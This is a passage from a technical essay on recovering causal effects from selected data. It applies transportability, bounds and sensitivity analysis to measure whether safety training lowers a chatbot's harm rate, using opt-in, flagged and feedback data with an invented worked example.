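Two separate difference nodes, one pointing at opting in and one at the kind of conversation, would not represent this association, because the graph would still imply that these two variables are independent within each population. The analyst has to treat the causes of entry together and use their joint distribution in deployment.

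If the response itself influences entry, as when a filter reads it, the analyst could still draw S → Y to show that harm is more common in the flagged data, but this would leave out the reason, which is useful.

R may also combine several steps. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials*, separate the invitation to join a trial from the decision to take part, because different things influence each. A chatbot developer that excludes business accounts has never invited them, while a consumer who leaves data sharing off has chosen not to take part. One of the paper's conditions is *positivity*, which here means that every relevant kind of person has some chance of being invited and, once invited, some chance of taking part. Business accounts have no chance of being invited, so consumer data can stand in for them only if the two kinds of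 account produce the same results once the other recorded variables are fixed.

Taking part can also change the outcome. Dahabreh and colleagues cite an experiment that randomized whether people gave informed consent before taking a placebo. Those who had not given consent rated their sleep as better. Chatbot users who know that staff may read their conversations might say less about a crisis, which would add an arrow from R to Y. The usual formulas would then give the harm rate in a world where the developer could read everybody's conversations, which may differ from the rate in deployment.

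### What the theorems require

Formally, an effect is recoverable if it is identifiable from the graph and the available data, some or all of which are selected.

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) prove in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that the harm rate under a given model, P(y | x), is recoverable from selected data alone if and only if Y and R are independent given X. If they are independent, the rate in the evaluation data equals the rate in deployment. Otherwise, no estimation technique or amount of data can recover the deployment rate without further assumptions.

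The same test applies when the analyst holds more variables fixed. In the opt-in example, the test fails for the overall harm rate because the kind of conversation connects harm with opting in. The test succeeds within each kind, so the developer can use opted-in data to recover the effects of −0.2 points in ordinary conversations and −6 points in at-risk ones. The developer lacks only the proportions needed to combine the two effects, and could reasonably publish them separately.

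Bareinboim and Tian (2015), in *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias*, extend the result to interventions. In a graph with no unmeasured common causes, the effect of X on Y is recoverable from selected data alone if and only if R is not downstream of Y or of any variable that would still be upstream of Y if X were removed. Whether R is downstream is judged in the original graph, with X included. This means that harm can't influence entry, and neither can anything that affects harm other than through the model.

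Entry can be far from random and still pass this test. A developer might store all of the new model's conversations and a random tenth of the old model's, or collect data mainly from one brand of phone. Neither would bias the result if the model that answers is chosen at random and phone brand is unrelated to harm. If users chose their own model, the first plan would fail, because the kind of conversation would influence the choice of model and therefore entry. People probably decide whether to share a conversation partly based on its content, so most opt-in data will fail the test too.

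Bareinboim and Tian's RC algorithm is for graphs with unmeasured common causes. Like the algorithm for transport formulas, it works on groups of variables linked by unmeasured common causes. It recovers each group that contains nothing upstream of R, removes that group and tries again, since the removal may have cut other variables off from R. It fails if every remaining group contains something upstream of R. Correa, Tian and Bareinboim (2018) proved in *Identification of Causal Effect in the Presence of Selection Bias* that when RC fails, no other method can succeed with the same graph and data.

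Unselected data make more effects recoverable. Suppose a set of variables Z, recorded before the model responds, blocks all confounding between X and Y, and X and Z together separate Y from R. If the developer has Z for everyone, then, as Bareinboim and colleagues show,

P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z, R=1) P(z)

This is the transport formula, except that the first factor does not have to come from an experiment. Assigning treatment by coin toss removes the confounding, so the difficult condition is that Y must be separated from R.

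The developer may not need unselected data on every variable in Z. Correa, Tian and Bareinboim, in *Generalized Adjustment Under Confounding and Selection Biases*, give the example of a drug whose effect researchers want to learn from hospital records. The analysis has to adjust for a genetic condition and for headaches, and people with headaches are more likely to come to the hospital. Testing the general population for the genetic condition would be expensive. It is also unnecessary, because the headaches account for selection and their frequency in the population is enough:

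P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z₁, z₂, R=1) P(z₁ | z₂, R=1) P(z₂)

Here z₁ is the genetic condition and z₂ is headaches. By the same reasoning, chatbot reviewers could judge users' state of mind from opted-in conversations alone and use an automated count of topics for all users, provided that topic accounts for the whole connection between opting in and harm. Adding more unselected data can make the adjustment invalid, though. This happens in another of the paper's graphs, where the adjustment is valid with unselected data on one variable but not if the analyst also uses unselected data on a second.

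*Identification of Causal Effect in the Presence of Selection Bias* also contains a broader algorithm, IDSB, which combines selected and unselected data in ways that go beyond adjustment. Any formula it returns is correct, but the paper leaves open whether it finds every recoverable effect. A method that does find every recoverable effect is *complete*, and the results differ in this respect:

| Result | Data | Unmeasured common causes allowed? | Complete? |
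|---|---|---|---|
| Independence test for the harm rate under a given model | Selected only | Yes | Yes |
| Upstream test for the effect of an intervention | Selected only | No | Yes |
| RC algorithm | Selected only | Yes | Yes |
| Formula with Z for everyone | Selected and unselected | Yes | No |
| Generalized adjustment | Selected and some unselected | Yes | Only among adjustment formulas |
| IDSB algorithm | Selected and some unselected | Yes | Not known |

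A negative result is final when a developer has only selected data, but when the developer also has unselected data, there may be a formula that nobody has found yet.

### Opting in

The simplest graph has one recorded trait that influences both harm and opting in:

X → Y ← Z → R

Z affects both Y and R, so opted-in data alone are not enough to recover the effect. But Z also separates Y from R, so we can complete the calculation with the 90/10 split. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) focuses on effects like this one, which can be recovered only with the help of unselected data.

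*Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) considers experiments on selected people. A developer who randomizes models among opted-in users is running such an experiment. The paper's proofs use a *twin network*, which joins a graph of the actual world to a copy in which the treatment has been set. The two halves share background factors, so an analyst can check whether entry into the experiment in the actual world is independent of the outcome a person would have under the treatment. If the two are independent given Z, reweighting the experiment's results by Z recovers the effect in the whole population. The abstract describes the criteria as complete, but the two theorems state only sufficient conditions.

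They illustrate this with a simulated trial of a pneumonia drug. Half of all patients are severely ill. Severe cases have a 70% chance of entering the trial and mild cases have a 30% chance, and about 2,000 patients enrol.

| | Standard drug | New drug | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True recovery rate | 60.0% | 81.3% | 21.3 |
| Among enrolled patients | 52.9% | 76.8% | 24.0 |
| After reweighting by severity | 61.3% | 81.6% | 20.3 |

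Reweighting reduced the relative error in the recovery rate from −11.8% to +2.2% for the standard drug and from −5.5% to +0.4% for the new one. The difference between the drugs was less distorted even before reweighting, because selection had lowered both rates. In a second simulation, with a continuous outcome, He and colleagues increased the sample from 100 people to 4,000. The error of the reweighted estimate fell by more than half, while the error of the uncorrected one stayed about the same. Both simulations have a single, recorded cause of enrolment, so they confirm the formula but don't measure how often real enrolment is that simple.

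Now let an unrecorded trait U influence both harm and opting in:

X → Y ← U → R

U might be a tendency to hint at distress instead of stating it. No recorded variable blocks the path between Y and R. The two possible worlds described earlier both fit this graph and produce the same opted-in data and the same 90/10 split, but their effects are −0.78 and −0.36, so the effect is not recoverable from the data and the split.

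The standard example in economics is James Heckman's model of women's wages, based on 2,253 working women interviewed in 1967. Researchers can see a woman's market wage only if she has a job, and she takes a job only if it pays at least the lowest wage she would accept. If unrecorded influences on that minimum are correlated with unrecorded influences on wages, selection depends on an unseen cause of the outcome. Heckman's correction relies on linear equations and normally distributed errors. Hünermund and Bareinboim note that the effect in this model cannot be recovered without some stronger assumption about the form of the equations.

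A developer can sometimes avoid this problem without recording U. Suppose that people who only hint at distress are mostly new users, and that the only reason new users rarely opt in is that they have not found the setting. The path from harm to entry is then Y ← U ← account age → R. Holding account age fixed blocks this path, and the developer knows the age of every account. Bareinboim and colleagues make the general point that researchers need not measure the direct causes of entry if they measure a set of variables that blocks every path. This works here only if opting in is unrelated to hinting among accounts of the same age.

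### Flagging that depends on the outcome

Suppose a coin decides which model answers, and a filter reads each response. It flags 80% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones, whichever model wrote them and whatever the conversation is about. The graph is

X → Y → R

with the kind of conversation as another cause of Y. With the harm rates of the invented example, a million conversations per model would produce these counts:

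| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 19,000 | 11,200 |
| Harmful and flagged | 15,200 | 8,960 |
| Harmless responses | 981,000 | 988,800 |
| Harmless and flagged | 9,810 | 9,888 |
| Harmful share of flagged conversations | 60.8% | 47.5% |

The harmful share falls by 13.2 points among flagged conversations. The true fall is 0.78 points, about a seventeenth of that.

Random assignment doesn't remove the bias in flagged data. At-risk conversations make up 36% of the old model's flagged data and 22% of the new model's, although random assignment gave both models the same mix. Bareinboim and colleagues attribute this to a "virtual collider". The model and the background factors behind harm both influence Y, so restricting the data by a consequence of Y makes the model and those factors statistically dependent. Reweighting by conversation type doesn't remove the bias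 either. Within flagged data, the harmful share falls by 5.5 points in ordinary conversations and by 13.0 in at-risk ones, and weighting these 90/10 gives an estimated effect of −6.2 points.

The harm rates cannot be recovered from the flagged data, because the data would look the same if the filter flagged conversations at random and the models did harm in 60.8% and 47.5% of all conversations. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the general result with a pair of causal models that likewise produce the same selected data but imply different results for the whole population. A developer would reject random flagging as absurd, but doing so requires knowledge from outside the flagged data.

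One measure of the effect does survive. The odds of harm are the number of harmful responses divided by the number of harmless ones. Flagging multiplies these odds by 0.8/0.01 = 80 for both models, so the 80 cancels out when we divide the new model's odds by the old model's:

- flagged conversations: (8,960 / 9,888) ÷ (15,200 / 9,810) ≈ 0.585
- all conversations: (11,200 / 988,800) ÷ (19,000 / 981,000) ≈ 0.585

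This is the *odds ratio*. Case-control studies in medicine, which select people according to whether they have a disease, depend on the same cancellation. Since harm is rare in deployment, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the harm rates, which is 1.12/1.9 = 0.589. The developer can conclude that training cut the harm rate by roughly 41% without knowing either rate. If the odds ratio were 1, they could conclude that training had no effect on the overall rate.

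To convert this into percentage points, the developer also needs the overall harm rate across both models. Bareinboim and colleagues show that knowing how common the outcome is in the population can make P(y | x) recoverable. If half of all conversations used each model, the overall rate would be 1.51%. The new model accounts for 37.1% of the flagged harmful responses and 50.2% of the flagged harmless ones, so Bayes' rule gives harm rates of 1.12% for the new model and 1.9% for the old one. A random audit could estimate the overall rate, but a sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about 15 harmful responses, so the estimate would be imprecise.

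A developer who knows the flagging probabilities can recover the rates without the audit, using inverse probability weighting. Each flagged harmful response counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 harmful responses, and each flagged harmless response counts as 1/0.01 = 100 harmless ones. For the old model, this gives 15,200 × 1.25 = 19,000 harmful responses and 9,810 × 100 = 981,000 harmless ones, which recovers the rate of 1.9%. The same weights recover the new model's rate of 1.12%.

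Bareinboim and colleagues warn that researchers often have no way to learn such probabilities. A developer that built the filter is better able to learn them than most researchers, but small errors matter when the weights are large. If the developer believed the filter flagged 2% of harmless responses when it actually flagged 1%, the estimated effect would be −1.5 points, almost double the true effect.

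Most filters also give each response a score and flag everything above a threshold, so the probability that a particular response is flagged is either one or zero. The figure of 80% might then be an average over blatantly harmful responses, which the filter always flags, and subtly harmful ones, which it never flags. A response with a probability of zero would need a weight of 1/0, and no flagged response can represent it.

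Suppose the old model's 19,000 harmful responses per million consist of 15,200 blatant ones, which the filter catches, and 3,800 subtle ones, which it misses. After training, the filter catches 8,960. Multiplying by 1.25 is correct only if the subtle ones fell in proportion, to 2,240. If training mostly made harmful responses harder to spot, the subtle ones might have risen to 10,000. The total would then be 18,960 per million, so training would have barely reduced it. The filter would catch 8,960 in either case, and the odds ratio would be misleading too.

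The obvious remedy is to review a small random share of the responses below the threshold, so that every response has some chance of entering the data. If the share were one in a thousand, reviewers would read nearly 1,000 extra conversations per million. They would expect to find about ten subtly harmful responses if training had made harm subtler and about two if it had not. Counts this small would make the comparison noisy.

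Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, handle a hard threshold by making assumptions about the shape of the probability distributions. They require that any two situations with different average effects produce different selected data, and they prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for recovering the effect. One way to meet it is to assume that the logarithm of each probability density is a polynomial, as it is for the bell curve. The part of such a curve above a threshold determines the part below, so an analyst can extrapolate to responses that never enter the data. The result also requires that recorded variables account for all confounding, and it applies to continuous outcomes, such as a severity score, not to a yes-or-no judgement of harm. The developer would also have to trust that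 the curve keeps its assumed shape where there are no data, and a model that has learned to cause subtler harm could easily break that assumption.

### Replaying flagged conversations

A developer can also *replay* a flagged conversation by keeping its opening and having another model write the next response. Comparing the new response with the old one can give a biased result, because the old response is one of the reasons the conversation is in the data.

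In the example, 36% of the old model's flagged conversations are at-risk. Suppose that the kind of conversation is the only feature of an opening that affects harm. The new model would then respond harmfully to 0.36 × 4% + 0.64 × 0.8% = 1.9% of these openings. The old model's original responses were harmful in 60.8% of cases, so training would seem to have removed 97% of the harm. But if the *old* model responded to the same openings again, only 4.2% of its new responses would be harmful. An update that changed nothing would therefore appear to cut harm from 60.8% to 4.2%, because the filter selected occasions when the old model did unusually badly.

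The developer therefore needs fresh responses from both models. These show a fall from 4.2% to 1.9%, or 2.3 points. This is still larger than the deployment effect, because at-risk openings remain over-represented, but that part of the error is easier to correct. With Y for the response on file and Y′ for a fresh one, the graph is

X → Y′ ← Z → Y → R

A fresh response can't have influenced the flag, so holding the kind of conversation fixed separates Y′ from R. Weighting the fresh results 90/10 gives −0.78 points. The second response from the old model effectively turns a flagging problem into an opt-in problem with a recorded trait.

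The correction fails if some openings repeatedly provoke harm for unrecorded reasons. The filter over-represents those openings, and fresh responses to them will also be worse. If the developer knows the flagging probabilities and none of them is zero, it can weight each opening by 1.25 or 100, according to the logged response. This restores the deployment mix of openings, including their unrecorded features, and the developer can then average each model's fresh responses over that mix.

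### When training changes who is recorded

In the fourth graph, the model itself influences entry:

X → R ← Z → Y, with X → Y

The earlier helpline example, where harm only appeared to fall, fits this graph. The developer can correct the error if it has recorded the kind of conversation. Within each kind, both models have the same harm rate in the feedback data (1% for one kind and 10% for the other), and weighting these rates 90/10 gives 1.9% for both models. If Z is unrecorded, the effect can't be recovered. The problem is worse than with ordinary opt-in data, where a randomized comparison at least gives the right effect for the people in the sample.

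A difference between models in how often conversations enter the data can reveal a selection problem. Users sent feedback on 1.4% of the old model's conversations and 5.4% of the new model's. Since users were assigned to models at random, a gap that large means the model influenced whether they sent feedback. Equal rates would be less informative, because training could discourage one group of users from sending feedback and encourage another group of the same size.

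Training may also influence entry through something that affects harm, such as the length of the conversation:

X → length → Y and length → R

Length separates harm from entry, but the formula with P(z) is wrong here, as in the earlier example of suggested breaks, because length carries part of the treatment's effect. Bareinboim and colleagues exclude such variables from that formula. The developer can instead weight each model's results to match that model's own mix of lengths in deployment, as in the earlier example.

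If the model and the outcome both influence entry, even the odds ratio can be wrong. Suppose engineers tuned the filter on the old model's mistakes, so it catches 80% of the old model's harmful responses but only 40% of the new model's. The flagging factor is then 80 for the old model and 40 for the new one, so it no longer cancels. The odds ratio among flagged conversations would be 0.29, which suggests that training cut harm by 71% when it actually cut it by 41%. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the harm rates are not recoverable from this graph either. The developer could test for the problem by having people label a random sample of each model's responses and comparing what share of the harmful ones the filter catches.

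A developer can avoid these complications by deciding which conversations to study before either model responds, for example by sampling from users who chose their data settings before the launch. Then neither the model nor its response can affect which conversations enter the study, and the opt-in graphs apply. The developer still has to know which traits led people to choose those settings.

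## What can be said when the reasons for selection are partly unseen

A developer rarely knows every trait that led people to share their conversations. If an unrecorded trait also influences harm, the selection diagram has an arrow from the difference node directly to harm, and the effect on all users is not recoverable. No set of measurements separates the difference between the populations from the outcome, so the effect cannot be transported without further assumptions. Cinelli and Pearl (2020) start from this "impossibility" result in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*. Transport can be impossible even when the same functions generate the outcome in both populations. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives a simple case in which an unobserved common cause prevents it.

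Even then, a developer can calculate which effects are compatible with the data, and can narrow that range by adding assumptions.

### How far each assumption narrows the range

In the invented example, 75% of conversations are in the evaluation data. The average effect there is −0.432 points, which contributes 0.75 × (−0.432) = −0.324 points to the effect in deployment. In the other 25%, training could in principle have changed the harm rate by anything from −100 to +100 points. The *bounds* on the overall effect are therefore −25.3 and +24.7 points.

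Reading more opted-in conversations doesn't narrow the bounds, because their width is always twice the share of conversations that are unrecorded. If the effect in the recorded part stayed at −0.432, the developer would need records of about 99.6% of all conversations before the bounds alone showed that training reduced harm.

Assumptions do much more:

| Assumption about unrecorded conversations | Lowest effect (points) | Highest effect (points) |
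|---|---|---|
| None | −25.3 | +24.7 |
| Training raises harm in neither ordinary nor at-risk conversations | −25.3 | −0.324 |
| The old model's harm rates are known (1% and 10%) | −1.204 | +23.8 |
| Both of these | −1.204 | −0.324 |
| Training raises harm in neither kind, and helps no more than in recorded conversations of the same kind | −0.78 | −0.324 |

Knowing the old model's harm rates fixes the lower end of the range, because training can't remove more harm than there was. Under the old model, the unrecorded conversations contribute 0.18 × 1% + 0.07 × 10% = 0.88 points of harm. Assuming that training does not raise harm fixes the upper end. Neither condition narrows the range much alone, but together they reduce it from 50 points to less than one.

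The old model's rates might come from an automated classifier that reports only totals. Before a launch, the old model has served everyone and the new one only a test group, so a developer could plausibly have such totals for the old model alone. After the launch, the developer could use the same classifier to measure both.

The assumption that training raises harm in neither group deserves more suspicion. Without it, the range would include zero, so a developer can't cite the range as evidence that training was safe for people who opted out. The developer could at least check whether training raised harm in any subgroup of the recorded conversations.

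### Partial transportability

Such limits are hard to work out by hand in larger graphs. An effect is *partially transportable* if data from other populations confine it to a range narrower than the trivial one, which for a harm rate is 0 to 1. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* credits Jalaldoust and colleagues (2024) with studying this problem. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, provide an algorithm for it. They work on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action, observes a reward and tries to find the best action quickly. Data from elsewhere can help the learner find it sooner.

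Like the algorithm for exact transport formulas, theirs splits the effect into factors. For each factor, it looks for a source population where none of the mechanisms involved differ from those in the target. If the data from that source determine the factor, the algorithm uses the exact value. If they don't, for example because people there chose their own treatment, it falls back on bounds that Manski and Robins published around 1990:

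P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

Suppose users in some region choose the new model for 40% of conversations, and 1% of its responses are harmful. If everyone there had to use the new model, the outcomes of those 40% would not change, so the harm rate would be at least 0.4%. The other 60% could all be harmful, so the harm rate could be as high as 60.4%. The algorithm combines the limits for all the factors, repeats this for every usable combination of sources, and keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

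A year later, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) corrected the conditions of the proposition behind these bounds and replaced the earlier experimental results. Park and Lee prove that every bound from the revised algorithm is valid, though tighter ones may exist. The calculation treats the source probabilities as exact, so a developer would have to account for sampling error separately. If no source yields a usable formula, the range stays at 0 to 1.

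This would happen with the opt-in data. When the difference node points at harm, the evaluation data fail the test for the factor that contains harm, and the algorithm has no other source for that factor. Each model's harm rate could then be anywhere from 0 to 100%, which leaves a 200-point range for the effect. The simple calculation gave a 50-point range because it used the fact that evaluation users make up three-quarters of the deployment population. The transport algorithm doesn't use that fact, because it treats source and target as separate populations. It would be more useful to a developer who had another source, such as a study of volunteers in crisis, and was willing to assume that harm arises among them as it does among people who opted out.

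Even a wide range of possible effects can be enough to make a decision. Park and Lee discard any action whose highest possible reward is below the lowest possible reward of some other action. A developer with several versions of safety training could rule some out in the same way, without knowing the exact effect of any.

### One number for the unseen difference

Bounds treat far-fetched and likely possibilities alike. A *sensitivity analysis* shows how the conclusion changes when an assumption is wrong by stated amounts, and the reader must judge which amounts are believable.

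The estimate of −0.78 assumes that training helps at-risk users who did not opt in as much as those who did. Suppose instead that the effects differ by d points, so that the effect among those who did not opt in is −6 + d. Their conversations are 7% of all use, so the effect in deployment is

−0.78 + 0.07d

If d = 6, training does nothing for these users and the overall effect is −0.36. This is the second possible world from earlier, where people who only hint at distress opt out and the new model misses the hints. At the other extreme, training might remove all harm from their conversations. If the old model's harm rate there was 10%, then d = −4 and the overall effect is −1.06. The overall effect would be zero only if d were 11.1, with training raising harm among these users by about five points. The developer can therefore be fairly confident about the direction of the effect, but the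 estimate of its size could easily be off by half.

The formula still assumes that ordinary users who opted out are like those who opted in. If the effect among those who opted out differs by e points, the developer must add 0.18e to the result. A one-point difference matters more for ordinary conversations than for at-risk ones because ordinary conversations are more common, but it is also less likely when training changes the harm rate in ordinary conversations by only 0.2 points.

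Nguyen, Ebnesajjad and colleagues (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator*, developed this kind of analysis for randomized trials. They distinguish two situations. In the first, the trial recorded an effect modifier but nobody measured it in the target population. Their example is a programme to help people in drug and alcohol treatment stop smoking. In the trial, it cut smoking by about ten cigarettes a day, but it did less for people with more severe cigarette addiction. The average severity score in the trial was 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the national survey that represented the target population did not include the score. So they calculated the effect for every average from 3 to 5. It ranged from −9.87 to −5.13 cigarettes a day, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero even for the smallest effect, so the programme reduced smoking at any average in that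 range.

A developer could do this with hinting, if some people who hint do opt in. Suppose that 20% of opted-in at-risk users only hint at their distress, and that training cuts harm by 1 point for them and by 7.25 points for the others, an average of 6. Let h be the share who hint among at-risk users who did not opt in. Then d = 6.25 × (h − 0.2). If h is 0.8, d is 3.75 and the effect in deployment is about −0.52. A developer can form an opinion about h more easily than about d.

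In the second situation, nobody recorded the modifier anywhere. The correction is then the product of two unknowns:

(change in effect per unit of the modifier) × (difference in the modifier's average between target and trial)

Nguyen and colleagues point out that the modifier in this formula has to be the part of the unseen trait that remains after accounting for the recorded modifiers. If the trait were correlated with the kind of conversation, for example, reweighting by kind would already have corrected for part of it, and the formula would count that part twice.

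Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018) list the assumptions behind the first method in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*. The method assumes that the trial covers the whole range of the modifier found in the target population. The second possible world violates this assumption, because everyone who hints opts out and the evaluation data contain no examples of them. The method also assumes a specific model of how the modifier changes the effect. The paper warns that a linear model may be inappropriate for yes-or-no outcomes and gives versions for relative effects and odds ratios. The assumption that people with the same modifiers have the same effect inside and outside the trial can hold when effects are measured in percentage points and fail when they are measured as ratios.

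### Letting the harm rates differ directly

Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2022), in *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial*, avoid having to describe an unseen trait at all. They let the outcomes themselves differ between people inside and outside the study, after accounting for recorded variables. In the notation used here, with Z for the recorded variables and q for any fixed increasing function, the assumption is that

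P(Y(x)=y | z, R=0) is proportional to e^(η·q(y)) × P(Y(x)=y | z, R=1)

For a yes-or-no outcome, q can be the outcome itself. The odds of harm outside the evaluation data are then e^η times the odds inside, for the same model and kind of conversation. Each model can have its own η. When η is zero for both models, the usual reweighting is correct. The evaluation data cannot confirm or contradict any value of η, because they contain no outcomes for anyone outside them.

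The table applies this to all the opted-out conversations in the invented example. An η of 0.5 changes the odds by a factor of 1.65, and an η of 1 changes them by a factor of 2.72.

| Harm outside the evaluation data, compared with inside | Effect at η = 0.5 (points) | Effect at η = 1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher odds under both models | −1.02 | −1.33 |
| Higher odds under the new model only | −0.52 | −0.11 |
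| Higher odds under the new model, lower under the old | −0.19 | +0.43 |

If opted-out users are more prone to harm whichever model answers, −0.78 understates the benefit. The conclusion that training helps is threatened only if opting out is related to the effect of training. In the last row, the sign of the effect changes at about η = 0.66, when the odds differ by a factor of 1.9 in opposite directions for the two models. The second possible world lies between these cases, with η = 0 for the old model and η = 0.98 for the new one in at-risk conversations, while ordinary conversations are unaffected.

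Dahabreh and colleagues applied the method to a study of 2,099 patients with heart disease, of whom 780 were randomized to surgery plus medication or medication alone. Using the 1,688 patients with complete records, they estimated the ten-year risk of death and varied η from 0 to 1, with opposite signs for the two treatments to represent people entering the trial according to how much they would benefit. They considered the upper values fairly strong selection. Estimates for patients outside the trial changed more than estimates for all eligible patients, because the randomized patients' results do not depend on η.

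By Bayes' rule, the same model also implies that a person who would receive a harmful response has e^η times the odds of being outside the data, compared with a similar person who would receive a harmless one. A developer may find this odds ratio easier to judge than harm rates among people outside the data. For example, they could consider whether people who would receive a harmful response have 1.65 times the odds of keeping their conversations private as similar people who would not.

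### What counts as a plausible value

A sensitivity analysis is only as informative as the range of values it covers. Nguyen and colleagues recommend basing the range on other data from the target population or similar populations. When little information is available, they suggest using a wide range so that readers with better information can find the part that applies. Dahabreh and colleagues acknowledge that it is still uncertain how best to elicit such values from experts.

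Analysts often benchmark an unseen trait against a recorded variable. They leave that variable out, see how far the estimate moves, and assume that the unseen trait is about as influential. In the invented example, leaving out conversation type moves the estimate from −0.78 to −0.432, a change of 0.348 points. An unseen trait would move the estimate as far if d were about 5 in either direction, which gives a range from −1.13 to −0.43.

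This makes d = 5 meaningful, but not a maximum. A developer records topics partly because they are easy to record, whereas people may opt out to keep something hidden. The second possible world, with d = 6, lies slightly outside the benchmark range. It would be prudent to report both the benchmark range and the value of d at which the decision changes.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) apply benchmarking to language models in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. They distinguish omitted variables that are outside the text, such as a fact about the writer, from those that are in the text but are lost when a model converts it into numbers. The second kind matters to any developer who uses an automated classifier to reweight conversations, because a hint that a human reader would notice may have no effect on the classifier's output.

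They extend an earlier result on causal estimates to limit the error that omitted variables can cause in a model's estimated performance:

error ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Two of these quantities can be estimated from the data. σ measures how badly the recorded variables predict the outcome, and ν measures how unequal the weights must be to make the source data resemble the target. The analyst has to assume the other three. C_Y is how much the omitted variables would improve the prediction, C_D is how much they would change the weights, and ρ reflects how closely the two changes are correlated. The analyst can benchmark these three by hiding some recorded features and measuring how the prediction and the weights change.

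In one experiment, Lin and colleagues used results on a set of competition mathematics problems to estimate how GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, would perform on two altered sets. One set changed only surface details such as the numbers, and the other also changed the logic. Reweighting alone overestimated performance on both sets, and by more when the logic had changed. Because Lin and colleagues had the true results, they could work backwards to find how strong the omitted variables must have been. A developer could do the same with a small audited sample from outside the opt-in pool.

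Other experiments suggest that a value from one setting may be badly wrong in another. Lin and colleagues trained models to perform well even under the worst case that the bound allowed, and tried different values for the product of the three assumed quantities. Performance on the target data was best when the product was about 0.8 for a dataset on emotion and about 0.06 for one on hate speech. Larger values reduced performance, so too much pessimism was also harmful. These results concern the performance of a single model, and an error common to two models would cancel out of the difference between them.

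### The dispute over selection diagrams

Some researchers think that the impossibility result shows a weakness in selection diagrams. Huitfeldt (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine*, credits Pearl and Bareinboim with a lot of progress, but argues that medicine would benefit from more thought about how effects vary and how this relates to the scale used to measure them. Cinelli writes in a post that Huitfeldt and co-authors concluded that selection diagrams may not help with this and might be "throwing the baby out with the bathwater".

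Their dispute centres on Huitfeldt's Russian roulette example. In a trial in Los Angeles, 17.5% of those assigned to play die, compared with 1% of those who are not. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die over the same period. The problem is to predict what share of New Yorkers would die if they all had to play.

The answer depends heavily on which measure of the effect stays constant:

| What carries over from Los Angeles | Predicted deaths in New York |
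|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 21.5% |
| Ratio of the death rates | 87.5% |
| Odds ratio | 52.5% |
| Chance that the game kills someone who would otherwise survive | 20.8% |

The last answer is right, because a revolver with six chambers kills one player in six wherever people play. In the trial, the game killed (17.5% − 1%) / 99% = 1/6 of the players who would otherwise have lived. In New York, 5% would die anyway and a sixth of the other 95% would die from the game, for a total death rate of 20.8%.

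Anyone who understands the game can make this prediction, but a simple selection diagram doesn't support it. Death rates differ between the cities for reasons nobody recorded, so in the diagram the difference node points to death and the effect is not transportable.

Cinelli and Pearl reply that the diagram is right, because it contains no information about the game. To add that information, they first split the causes of death into poor health (H) and bad luck with the revolver (B), and draw an arrow from the difference node to H only. They then specify that a person dies if H occurs, or if the person plays and B occurs. So among people who would survive without playing, the game kills the same proportion in both cities.

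The calculation depends on a functional assumption about how causes combine, but this assumption can be relaxed. If the game might also save some people who would otherwise die, the theorem still limits mortality in New York to between 16.8% and 20.8%, as long as the chances of being killed or saved by the game are the same in both cities.

Safety training is meant to prevent harm, so it is more natural to apply this argument in the opposite direction. Suppose that training fixes 60% of the responses that the old model would have got wrong in at-risk conversations and never spoils a good one. If it fixes the same share for people who opted out, the *ratio* of the new harm rate to the old one also applies to them. If their old harm rate was 20%, their new rate would be 8%, and the effect in deployment would be −1.2 points. If training can also spoil good responses, with the same probabilities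 inside and outside the evaluation data, Cinelli and Pearl's theorem implies that the new rate is between 3.6% and 8%, and the effect in deployment is between −1.51 and −1.2 points. They also show that trials in several populations can determine these probabilities. A developer might be able to do the same with separate experiments in several languages, if the old model's harm rate differed between them and training fixed and spoiled the same shares of responses in each.

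The two sides are closer on substance than the dispute suggests, since they agree on the 20.8% and agree that a simple diagram can't deliver it. Cinelli and Pearl seem right that a detailed diagram is useful, because it shows exactly what the prediction depends on. They point out that revolvers in New York might have a different number of chambers, and a difference node would then have to point at B as well. But Huitfeldt also has a point, because the prediction here depends heavily on the equation, and an analyst who stopped at the first diagram would have given up too early.

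For safety training, the hard step is justifying leaving out the arrow into B. A revolver's chambers can be counted, but nobody has a comparable account of why training fixes some bad responses and not others. In the second possible world, it fixes none of the bad responses to people who hint. Cinelli and Pearl say that they do not address how scientists come to know such equations. A developer could use the recorded data to test whether training fixes the same share of failures across topics and languages. In the invented example it doesn't, since training removes 20% of the harm in ordinary conversations and 60% in at-risk ones.

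### A variable that affects entry but not harm

All these methods rely on judgement about people outside the data. A developer can sometimes learn about some of these people by varying how hard it tries to bring them in. Economists call a variable an *instrument* if it affects who enters the data but has no other connection with the outcome. *Generalizing experimental findings* (2022) includes instrumental variables among the strategies that sometimes work when no adjustment for recorded variables can.

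Suppose a developer shows a randomly chosen half of users a prompt asking them to share their conversations. With W for the prompt and U for unseen traits, the graph is

W → R ← U → Y ← X

Among at-risk users, 30% share without the prompt and 60% with it. A coin flip still determines which model answers. The measured effect is −6 points among sharers who saw no prompt and −4.5 among those who did. Half of the prompted sharers would have shared anyway, and the effect among them is −6. The prompt persuaded the other half, and the effect among them must be −3, since (−6 − 3)/2 = −4.5. The developer has learned that more reluctant sharers benefit less, even though no recorded variable explains why.

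This reasoning requires several conditions:

- The prompt changes how many people share. The data can confirm this.
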